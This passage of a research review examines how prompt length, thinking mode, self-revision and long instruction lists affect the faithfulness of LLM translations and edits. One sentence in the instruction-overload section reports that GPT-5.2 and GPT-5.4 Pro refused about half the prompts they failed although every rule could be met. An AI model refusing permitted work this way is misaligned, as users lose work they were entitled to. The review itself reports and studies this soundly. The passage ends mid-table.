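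Much of the shorter prompts' advantage was resistance to typing errors. The experiment never altered the source text or the language names, so a short prompt had little other text to misspell. Realistic misspellings were almost unrelated to translation quality with one short prompt, but strongly related to it with a longer one. The shortest prompt, which had no errors added, did reasonably well but not as well as the best of the others. The best prompt for one model was sometimes the worst for another. The prompts also differed in wording and layout, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length.

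Flawed prompts also rarely changed what the translation said. Schmidtová and colleagues found that most of the lower scores came from extra text around the translation, such as "here is your translation", a repeat of the source, or a comment on the prompt. A person could easily delete this text, but a program that publishes the output automatically could not. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected a worse translation.

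### Scores that fall when a translation fits its brief

In Lai and Li's study, the human evaluators' ranking of the four prompts was the exact reverse of the ranking by BLEU score, with the full brief first for the evaluators and last on BLEU. A metric that compares a translation with a single human version can penalize any departure from that version, including one the user requested. The same problem lowered COMET scores in the experiments by Merx and colleagues.

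Nishimwe and colleagues show the problem most directly because they swapped guidelines between collections. In one collection, taken from Reddit, the reference translations replace slang and odd spelling with standard language. Guidelines to preserve such features lowered Gemma's COMET score on that collection and raised it on the other three, whose references preserve more of them. The Reddit collection's own guidelines hardly changed Gemma's score there, since the model already tended to write standard language. A user who saw only the lower Reddit score might conclude that instructions to stay close to the source's style cause drift.

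Some of the loss may still be real. Gemma wrote ungrammatical or repetitive phrases when imitating informal writing. It also scored lower on three of the four collections, on a metric that doesn't use reference translations, when it used the guidelines that preserved the most slang and odd spelling. But that metric tends to favor standard language, so it can't show how much of the loss came from errors.

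Reference-based metrics can also miss serious failures. When Gemma 3 4B received briefs for Javanese, its COMET score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 even though nearly half of its outputs failed, mostly because they were in the wrong language. Merx and colleagues think COMET did not detect the Indonesian text as an error.

Nishimwe and colleagues recommend giving a model judge the same guidelines as the translator when a particular style matters, and using several reference translations when it doesn't. Competitions are also beginning to use instructions. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that the main task would include instructions on how to translate each text. But the experiment with the hidden brief suggests that a judge shown the user's instructions may be too lenient.

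Checking a specific fact, such as a person's gender, avoids much of this dispute. English often leaves gender unstated where other languages must express it, so a translator may have to find it in the previous sentence. Merx and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on such sentences in eight languages, counting a translation as correct only if it used words of the right gender and none of the wrong one. The model was right 47.0% of the time with the sentence alone, 67.5% with the surrounding text and 72.9% with a brief. In a separate test where the sentence itself made the gender clear, a brief that repeated it still raised accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2%.

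## Does thinking first make a translation more or less faithful?

Unlike briefs and guidelines, which give a model more to read before it translates, thinking mode has the model write more. Studies from late 2025 and early 2026 mostly found that thinking left translations no better or slightly worse, but two later studies found that it improved them. Only one of these studies scores meaning separately, and it found that thinking helped recent models on difficult sentences. Asking a model to revise its own draft tends to make the translation more fluent but not more accurate.

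### Little benefit in the earlier studies

Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, had six Qwen3 models translate English sentences into ten languages. In one condition, the models could first write up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning. In the other, an empty reasoning block in the prompt made them translate directly. The two conditions usually differed by less than 0.5 points on MetricX, or half a minor error, and direct translation did slightly better.

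The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored on average about 0.27 points worse with thinking. Most of that gap comes from Kazakh and Lithuanian; it averages about 0.1 in the other eight languages. BLEU, the word-overlap score, was higher with thinking in five languages and lower in the other five.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent losses. The researchers tested four models on nine languages with XCOMET, a COMET metric on which higher is better. Thinking lowered the score in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the exception was Claude 4 Opus translating into Farsi. The last column of the table shows how many times per trace the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively", which the researchers took as a sign that it was considering another translation.

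| Model | With thinking | Without thinking | Alternatives per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 | 0.006 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 0.107 |

When models reason about mathematics, they often try several approaches and go back to correct mistakes. They did little of this in the translation traces. They split the text into segments, translated each in turn, and rarely returned to an earlier choice. Rajaee and colleagues argue that such reasoning adds little to what the model could have produced by translating directly.

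That may explain why thinking failed to help, but it doesn't explain the losses well. Claude's traces contained the fewest alternatives, yet it lost the least. Command A's traces contained far more, and it lost three times as much. DeepSeek-R1 also lost 6.5 to 8.9 points in Japanese, Korean and Chinese but no more than 3.5 in any other language. Besides, counting two English words is a crude way to measure exploration.

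Using better reasoning from another model did not reliably improve translations either. When Rajaee and colleagues inserted Claude's reasoning traces into DeepSeek-R1, its translations improved, but the same traces did not help Command A.

Training on a different kind of trace did help. The researchers had a translation model draft a translation of each document, revise it for accuracy, revise it for fluency, and then produce a final version. They kept only the documents whose final version beat the draft by at least 0.5 MetricX points, about 28,000 of 320,000. A model trained to reason through such revisions translated better than one trained on the translations alone. Zebaze and colleagues similarly found that a small Gemma model improved when trained on traces that contained attempted translations, but not when trained on explanations of how to translate a sentence. In both studies, however,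 the quality of the translations in the training data mattered more than the reasoning.

In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) varied how long models could think. The scores of Qwen3 and another family of open models rose slightly when the thinking limit went from zero to about 100 tokens, then mostly stayed level up to 2,000.

The researchers also forced models to keep reasoning when they were about to stop, by replacing the end marker with the word "wait" once per translation. This often added 100 to 200 tokens. They tested eight models with four quality scores and two limits on thinking, and scores fell in 55 of the 64 comparisons. The extra reasoning probably added noise or repetition. But the models would not have written it on their own, so this result is poor evidence that ordinary thinking does harm.

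### Gains in the newer studies

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (August 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *M-GATE*. They compared the same model with and without reasoning 27 times, and reasoning improved translation every time. The average gain was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.20 gained 0.085, and two Mistral models gained 0.025 and 0.048.

In M-GATE, a model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages, then translates the result back into English in a separate request. Three model judges compare the two English sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average gain is equivalent to 0.2 points on that scale. The judges rate only whether the meaning is the same, not the wording or style. This makes M-GATE a more direct test of faithfulness than XCOMET or MetricX, whose scores also fall when a translation is clumsy.

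The English sentences are short, with a median of 12 words, but hard to translate. In "The composer scored the film in under three weeks", the model has to recognize that "scored" refers to music. Other sentences test whether the translation preserves who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" might become "the concerns were dismissed", which no longer identifies who dismissed them. The comparisons use the harder half of the 100 sentences.

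Three professional linguists also scored 300 round trips, and their average correlated with the judges' average at 0.78. But neither the linguists nor the judges saw the translation in the other language. A model could translate an English idiom word for word into nonsense and then recover the idiom on the way back. Thinking might also help mainly on the return trip, by letting the model work out what a poor translation was meant to say. The consistent gain is therefore good evidence that thinking preserves meaning across the round trip, but weaker evidence that it improves the translation a foreign reader would see.

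*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing one-way translations with human references in 54 languages. Each prompt included the whole source document. With thinking, the MetricX score improved by 0.261 for Gemma 4 31B (from 3.581 to 3.320) and by 0.391 for Qwen3-32B (from 6.645 to 6.254). The scores of two smaller models improved by 0.248 and 0.126.

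### What could explain the disagreement?

Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with thinking in the study by Zebaze and colleagues and better in the one by Marmonier and colleagues. Both studies used MetricX, so a difference in model or metric is less likely to explain the conflicting results.

| Study | Model | Texts | Languages | Measure | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebaze and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Single sentences | 10 | MetricX | 0.27 worse |
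| Marmonier and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | WMT24++, with whole document | 54 | MetricX | 0.39 better |
| Marmonier and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | WMT24++, with whole document | 54 | MetricX | 0.26 better |
| Rajaee and colleagues | Four models | WMT24++ | 9 | XCOMET | 0.3 to 3.8 worse |
| Burkert and colleagues | 27 comparisons | Short, hard sentences | 29 | Meaning after a round trip | 0.05 better on average |

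How new the models are may partly explain the conflicting findings, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model got opposite results. The models in M-GATE's comparisons are all newer than the four that lost quality in the study by Rajaee and colleagues, and developers may have improved how models reason about language. But when Marmonier and colleagues tested Qwen3 and the newer Gemma 4 on the same texts, both families improved with thinking, and Qwen3-32B gained the most.

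Model size is an even weaker explanation, since thinking helped a Gemma model with 4 billion effective parameters but hurt the much larger Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1.

The choice of metric doesn't explain the two Qwen3-32B results either. It could explain part of the difference between M-GATE and the study by Rajaee and colleagues, since a translation can keep the source's meaning and still read less naturally. However, Burkert and colleagues report that Skorobogat and colleagues (2026), who also developed a round-trip test, found that reasoning versions of models did not reliably do better on real multilingual tasks and sometimes did worse.

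Whether thinking helps does not clearly depend on text length. Thinking helped with M-GATE's very short sentences and with the passages that Marmonier and colleagues presented within full documents, but not with the single sentences that Zebaze and colleagues used.

The data cannot fully isolate the effect of language, because Rajaee and colleagues tested different models from Marmonier and colleagues. The nine languages in the first study are all among the 54 in the second, and both studies drew their texts from WMT24++, a collection of news, fiction, speech and social media posts. Thinking doesn't seem to simply help with languages a model knows less well, because Qwen3-32B lost the most from it in Kazakh and Lithuanian, where its translations were among its worst.

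Two other differences may matter more for Qwen3-32B. Marmonier and colleagues supplied the surrounding document, which gives a model more to reason about. They also used instructions to encourage reasoning or ask for an immediate answer, and these might have affected the translations in other ways. Zebaze and colleagues instead turned thinking off with an empty reasoning block. Neither study varied these conditions separately. A useful test would give Qwen3-32B the same passages with and without their documents, and turn thinking off by each method.

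The difficulty of the text may also matter. Reasoning is more likely to help with an ambiguous word than with a sentence that the model already translates well. M-GATE's results fit this idea, but Li and colleagues found exceptions. When Grok 3 Mini reasoned more, its translations of ambiguous words got slightly better, but its translations of sentences with ambiguous grammar and no context to resolve it got slightly worse.

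All these effects are small compared with the differences between models. Gemma 4 31B without thinking scored 2.7 MetricX points better than Qwen3-32B with thinking.

### Asking for the steps one at a time

A user can also make a model work in stages without thinking mode. In a popular version that Briakou and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model analyzes the text for idioms and other difficulties, writes a draft, refines it, and proofreads it.

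In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) compared this procedure with a much simpler one, in which the model translated the text directly and the researchers then asked it three times to translate again and improve the result. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight languages, using short segments and documents of up to 150 words.

Analyzing the text before translating it improved the draft only slightly at most, and mainly for documents. Most of the improvement came from asking the model to translate again, and nearly all of that came from the first repeat. With GPT-4o-mini, a direct translation plus one repeat scored higher than a translation produced through analysis, drafting and refinement.

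Wu and colleagues also checked whether the written analysis influenced the draft. GPT-4o listed the differences between a draft written after the analysis and one written without it, then judged how many matched something in the analysis. The analysis clearly affected the wording, but the differences matched it about as often in drafts that became worse as in drafts that became better. If a model misreads an idiom in its analysis, for example, and then follows that analysis, it will carry the mistake into the translation.

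Wu and colleagues measured quality with overall scores such as COMET, so their experiment doesn't show whether repeating the request corrected the meaning or only improved the style.

### Polishing the draft instead of consulting the source

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, separated the two. They had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs, then revise their translations up to four times. They recommend that the model translate a document of about 2,000 words as a whole, then revise the translation one segment at a time. The model normally sees the full source and the full draft as it revises.

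A model judge marked errors in accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. Each score starts at 100 and, per 1,000 tokens, loses 1 point for each minor error, 3 for each major error and 5 for each critical error. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B after four rounds with different instructions. The overall score counts every error, so it isn't an average of the others.

| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall |
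|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 91.2 | 86.0 | 93.3 | 70.5 |
| Improve the translation | 90.6 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 74.0 |
| Improve it without seeing the source | 85.0 | 88.3 | 95.6 | 68.7 |
| Correct accuracy errors only | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 73.4 |
| List the errors, then revise | 92.4 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 77.4 |

The general instruction to improve the translation raised fluency by 2.4 points, but accuracy fell by 0.6. The model changed 39% of the words, but few of those changes can have corrected misunderstandings of the source, or accuracy would have risen.

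Hiding the source made almost no difference to fluency, apparently because polishing depends mostly on the draft and the model's knowledge of the target language. But accuracy fell by 6.2 points, equivalent to about six more minor errors or two more major ones per 1,000 tokens, even though the prompt included an instruction not to change the meaning. Accuracy kept falling with each round, to 87.7 after one, 86.2 after two and 85.2 after three.

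Suppose, for example, that a draft translation of the clinic's paragraph clumsily says that the trial "proves not" that the new pump is safer. A reviser who cannot see the source might change this to "the trial proves that the pump is no safer". The new sentence is clearer, but the source says only that the trial did not prove the pump safer. A reviser who checked the source would notice the difference. A model that has the source but relies mainly on the draft could make the same mistake, although the small drop in accuracy with the general instruction suggests that having the source prevents most such mistakes.

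Professional translators found a similar pattern when they marked errors in translations by four other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3. General refinement lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points for three of the models but raised it by 3.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least accurate drafts. The step-by-step procedure lowered accuracy for all four, by 2.1 to 6.0 points, compared with an ordinary translation of the document.

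Another comparison was more favorable to refinement. Translators saw DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions side by side and chose the more accurate one. Excluding ties, they preferred the revision in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones. For fluency, they preferred the revision in 78 of 80 cases across the two languages. Refinement therefore improved fluency much more reliably than accuracy.

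Tan and colleagues also calculated how probable DeepSeek-V3 considered each version, first with the source and then without it:

score with source = log p(translation | source) ÷ number of tokens

score without source = log p(translation) ÷ number of tokens

After four rounds, the score without the source had risen by 0.057, and the score with the source had fallen by 0.175. The revised text was more typical of the target language but less probable as a translation of that source. The fall partly reflects how the draft was written. DeepSeek-V3 had chosen the most probable next token at each step given the source, so almost any rewriting was likely to lower that score. The rise in the score without the source is better evidence of polishing than the fall.

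Refining a translation doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. One prompt told the model to fix only mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated terms, and to leave everything else unchanged. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 92.9 but barely improved its fluency. In that model and five others, it gave higher accuracy than the general instruction. As in the experiments on bug fixing, a longer prompt did less damage when it specified what the model could change.

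Asking Qwen3-32B to list the errors before revising improved accuracy and fluency. Listing errors is also a form of written reasoning, but it requires the model to look for specific faults in the draft. The lists were unreliable, and Qwen3-32B reported 2.7 times as many errors as the judge did. But this method lowered accuracy in three of the four models that the translators assessed, though by less than the general instruction did.

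A revision can also move away from the source's wording without losing its meaning. When Marmonier and colleagues asked models for a series of improved translations, each version scored as less literal than the one before on an index based on features such as word order and grammatical structure. Human translations were less literal than those of every system in the study, so a less literal translation is not necessarily less faithful.

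### Revising a draft that is better than the model's own

Thinking seems to help more with revision than with direct translation, at least when a model revises its own work. Li and colleagues had Qwen3 models revise translations the models had drafted themselves. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters often failed to improve their drafts without thinking, but consistently improved them with 500 or 1,000 tokens of thinking. Qwen3-32B improved its drafts even without thinking, and adding thinking brought no further improvement.

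The results were different when Marmonier and colleagues asked models to revise human translations. The table gives MetricX scores, where lower is better. The human drafts scored 3.02.

| Model | Its own translation, with thinking | Human draft revised without thinking | Human draft revised with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.14 | 3.28 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.74 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
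| Gemma 4 31B | 3.32 | 2.90 | 2.76 |

Both Qwen3 models made the human drafts worse, more so when they thought first. Only Gemma 4 31B improved on them. The metric compared each revision with a professional's edit of the same draft, which favors models that change little. Even so, the result fits an experiment by Tan and colleagues. When they had the fairly weak Qwen2.5-14B revise DeepSeek-V3's translations, the overall score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised the weaker model's translations, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

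The models also tended to leave literal translations alone and rewrite the more idiomatic ones, whereas human editors were more likely to change the literal ones.

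## Can too many instructions crowd out the source?

In experiments with long lists of instructions, models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows, which partly supports the overload explanation. But few of these experiments gave the model a source text to preserve, so the link to drift is mostly inferred.

### Ten instructions at 97% each

Suppose a model follows any single instruction 97% of the time, and that failing at one has no effect on the others. Its chance of following all n instructions is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for ten instructions and 54% for twenty. With twenty instructions, nearly half of its outputs break at least one, even though the model follows the twentieth as reliably as the first and so isn't overloaded.

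Overload means that the 97% itself falls as the list of instructions grows. Detecting it requires measuring how often a model follows each instruction as well as how often it follows all of them. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Instructions Multiply*, using 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. They kept each task the same and added one to ten compatible instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum length, a set number of bullet points or a ban on commas.

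The table gives percentages for five of the models. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each model would have followed all ten instructions if each one had stayed as easy to follow as it was alone.

| Model | Each instruction, one given | Each instruction, ten given | All ten | All ten, from compounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 98 | 96 | 64 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 60 |
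| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 19 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 55 | 0 | 11 |

All five models did worse than compounding alone predicts, so their success with each instruction did decline, though only slightly in the best models. GPT-4o's fell by nine points. That drop compounded into a much larger loss, and the model followed all ten instructions only 21% of the time.

The estimate is rough because some instructions are harder than others. Harada and colleagues made a more careful one for six models by multiplying the success rates of the specific instructions in each prompt. Their predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 points on average when they used rates measured with one instruction at a time, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured in prompts with ten. The smaller error also suggests that failures on different instructions are largely independent.

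Some steep drops may have more specific causes. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short Python functions with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five others. One of those five required the MIT License notice, which is usually laid out with a 78-character line. Adding a comment mark and a space makes that line too long. Harada and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it would account for so sharp a drop better than a general loss of capacity would.

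Model judges can hide the problem. GPT-4o approved 65.7% of the outputs written under ten instructions, while the checking program approved 21.3%.

### From dozens of rules to thousands

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Even the best models included only 68% of the words when given 500. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o declined exponentially. When many words were specified, most errors were omissions.

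Newer models do far better on this test. The software company Arize repeated it in about May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize raised the number into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at about 750.

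These figures count individual words, so even a 99% score at 5,000 means about 50 words are missing. Including a word is also one of the easiest rules to follow, because the model can put it anywhere and write whatever makes it fit.

The limits are much lower for harder rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) combined up to 12 rules from a set of 36 kinds, such as writing an exact number of sentences, making each sentence longer than the last or never repeating a word. Once there were seven rules, GPT-5.5 satisfied all of them less than half the time. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

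Averaged over all 15 models, the success rate for each rule followed a simple formula, where k is the number of rules:

success rate per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

The average rate at which models followed each rule fell from 72% with one rule to 41% with eight, with each added rule lowering it by about 8% of its previous value. Models satisfied all eight rules only 5.7% of the time. If every model had followed each rule independently 41% of the time, that figure would be less than 0.1%. It is higher because the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones produced most of the perfect outputs.

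Some of this decline came from output limits and refusals rather than overload. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus had been using up their output limit on reasoning. When Vasileva raised it, DeepSeek's success rate fell much more slowly, and Claude moved from tenth place to second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, although every rule in those prompts could have been satisfied.

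Telling three of the models to plan before writing did not raise the number of rules they could follow. Adding a second pass to correct the output, or taking the best of five attempts, generally let models follow one or two more.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rule. Its final row shows the percentage expected from compounding alone, based on Claude Sonnet 5's result with ten rules.

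| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, compounding alone | 93.8 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 59.9 | 46.4 |

Sonnet 5 fell far below the prediction, so individual rules must have become harder to follow. But part of the reason may be the essay's limited length, which leaves less room for each additional required word.

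Eliav also wrote the rules in four formats: plain text, continuous prose, a table, and Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. No format was reliably best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points, helping some models and hurting others.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse when it received 40 or more rules as prose or a table. In many of these cases, its reply contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. This happened in only one model, and it looks more like a failure to separate reasoning from output than a general effect of long lists.

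### Leaving out what a model does anyway

If adding instructions makes the others less reliable, one remedy is to write fewer. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined which instructions a writer could safely omit. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products.

Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt had 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in about 5% of its outputs.

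Success fell by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. A few requirements conflicted with others, as when a product description had to be easy to skim and also follow other formatting rules. But many of the requirements with lower success had no obvious conflict, and Yang and colleagues attribute those losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions.

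One argument for leaving requirements out of a prompt is that models often meet them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Stating a requirement that a model already meets reliably makes the list longer for little benefit.

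Yang and colleagues then used a search program to choose which requirements to state, and scored the outputs on all 20 requirements, stated or not. For Llama 3.3, this shortened the prompts by 41% to 45% and improved the average score by 3.8%.

But omitting a requirement makes the result less dependable. On average, models met requirements 22.6% less often when the prompt left them out. Large drops in success after a model update were also almost twice as common for those requirements. One routine update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

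An editing prompt can leave out requirements the model already meets. A user who asks for a grammar correction, for example, probably doesn't need to ask for correct spelling. But an instruction to preserve the source should be one of the last to cut, because such instructions consistently reduced over-editing in the bug-fixing experiments.

A detail can also mislead a model. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) made programming problems vaguer by removing a requirement, using less precise words or adding typing errors. With short problem descriptions, these changes broke about five solutions for every two they fixed. With long descriptions, whose examples and notes repeat much of the information, the changes fixed about as many solutions as they broke.

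In one problem about finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the description included a maximum road length and a warning about very large numbers. The model used a method that works only for certain road layouts. Removing the maximum length led it to the right method.

Random variation between runs could also produce the even split on long descriptions, so the split is weaker evidence than it looks. But 69 of the problems improved consistently in several models when details were deleted, which suggests that some of those details were harmful.

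### Is the damage due to length or content?

A prompt with more instructions is usually longer too. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from the prompts of real AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. *AGENTIF* reports that models rarely follow overly long instructions perfectly and recommends splitting the work into smaller tasks. But when length and the number of constraints rise together, we can't tell from such prompts which one causes the mistakes.

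Longer input can make models perform worse even without any new instructions. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a test in which models had to search a text for a fact that shared no wording with the question. All 13 models did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as well. A typical set of editing instructions is far shorter than that, but the source text may be that long.

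Eliav also tested hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported) by varying text length. In an experiment separate from the one with the essay rules, the models answered questions about an invented universe described in texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. They never made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts the text didn't contain.

The number of rules never changed, so the result doesn't show that adding instructions is safe. It also doesn't prove that the models detected what was missing, because a model that refused every question would get the same perfect score. In another part of the experiment, where the question included a false statement, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000.

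Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, separated the effect of length from that of content more directly. They studied skills, which are files of instructions that programmers add to a coding agent's prompt. They gave agents a skill suited to their web project, a skill of equal length for unrelated technology, or no skill. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved within two attempts.

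| Model | Matching skill | Unrelated skill of equal length | Difference due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The unrelated skill accounted for most of Claude Sonnet 4's loss, and it hurt Qwen3-Coder more than the matching skill did. It had little effect on DeepSeek or GPT-5.1, which did slightly worse because of the matching skill's content. These average effects are small, and GPT-5.1's overall loss could be due to chance. The matching skills helped in 17% to 36% of the pairings, depending on the model.

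The unrelated skill is an imperfect control for length because it is also a list of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 may have done worse because of the extra words or because it had to work out that the instructions didn't apply.

Repeating a prompt avoids that problem because it makes the prompt longer without adding new instructions. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated the prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a test of using software tools over several turns of conversation.

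| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 228 | 22.9 |
| Standard, repeated | 452 | 23.6 |
| With two relevant instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| With all the relevant instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Doubling the prompt's length by repetition made no real difference, while adding instructions such as to stop once the request was complete raised the score by more than half. Each prompt was run only once, and scores on this test can vary by up to 3 points, but the gain was far larger. At the length of an ordinary editing prompt, the content of the instructions probably matters much more than the number of words.

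### From missed rules to lost content

In most of the experiments on long lists, models wrote new text and could choose content that suited the rules. If a report has to include "customer" and "logistics", the model can write about deliveries. A model correcting the clinic's paragraph has to apply its rules to content someone else chose. That could make each rule harder to follow, but the experiments don't test this. They also count missed rules rather than lost content.

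Kutomanov's own experiment comes closest to editing. GPT-4o mini received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another throughout. A program could calculate the correct output, so Kutomanov could check 642,430 replacements. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when the replacements were most frequent. This measure doesn't show how often the model changed words it should have left alone, and because the text was meaningless, the experiment couldn't test whether the model would distort a source's claims.

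The evidence on whether added rules harm the main task is mixed. In the programming test by Harada and colleagues, the share of functions that worked stayed fairly steady as style rules accumulated, even though the functions broke more of those rules. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the rules crowded out the task. But Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which a formatting requirement cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Because this was a single requirement, a conflict between the format and the task is a more likely cause than overload.

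There is still good reason to think preservation of the source is especially vulnerable to added instructions. Vasileva's tests included two rules that models followed 98% of the time when each was given alone: avoiding a particular word, and giving every sentence a minimum number of words. Across prompts with 1 to 12 rules, models avoided the word 90% of the time but met the sentence minimum only 53% of the time. Vasileva found that compliance generally falls fastest for rules a model must keep track of throughout a text.

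A preservation instruction also applies to every sentence, so a single lapse violates it. Suppose a model preserves the meaning of each sentence 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will produce a 40-sentence report with no mistakes 67% of the time. If extra instructions lower the rate for each sentence to 98%, the rate for the whole report falls to 45%. A user who checked only a few sentences would probably not notice the difference.

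The argument is weaker for light corrections. A model can satisfy "leave everything else unchanged" by copying, which models generally do well with ordinary prose, and it doesn't have to count anything. In a full rewrite, the model has to reword each sentence while preserving its meaning. In Kaliutau's audit, the model copied every protected sentence correctly but often changed the content of the sentences it had to reword. This fits the contrast between copying and rewording, but it doesn't show that the number of instructions caused the changes.

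A direct test would give a model the same source text with two, five and ten rules that don't require changing the content, such as rules about headings or date formats. It would pad the shorter prompts to the same length and count the claims that the output lost or altered. Vasileva lists the effect of added rules on the main task as a question for future work. Until someone runs such a test, Hofmann and colleagues' suggestion that extra instructions diluted a model's attention to simplifying a text remains a guess.

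## Do added instructions confuse the model about its main goal?

Overload depends on how many instructions a prompt contains, while objective confusion depends on what they ask for, so a single competing goal should be enough to cause it. A confused model can do the task but pursues the other goal, and its errors lean toward that goal. For example, if the user who wants the clinic's grammar corrected adds that the paragraph is for a newsletter, the model might return the upbeat version with "successfully tested" and "minor discomfort", which works as publicity but isn't a faithful correction. An overloaded model would be more likely to make scattered mistakes, such as missing an error or dropping a number.

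The competing goal can come from three places. A side requirement in the prompt can displace the main task, as may have happened when a small model given a translation brief answered questions in the source instead of translating them. The model can also apply its own idea of a better text, or the values and beliefs it acquired in training can override the source's content. The last two can happen even with a one-line prompt.

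### Requirements the model had already met

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether side requirements can stop a model from doing a task it is able to do. They gave models math problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks, and kept the ones each model solved. They then turned five features of the successful answer into constraints, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if a correct solution had 20 sentences, the constraint might require at least 18.

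The model then received the same task with the five constraints attached. It could have passed by repeating its first answer, which already met them. A manual check of 200 constraints found that 195 matched the original answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models, out of the 21 tested, solved again.

| Model | Math | Multi-fact questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
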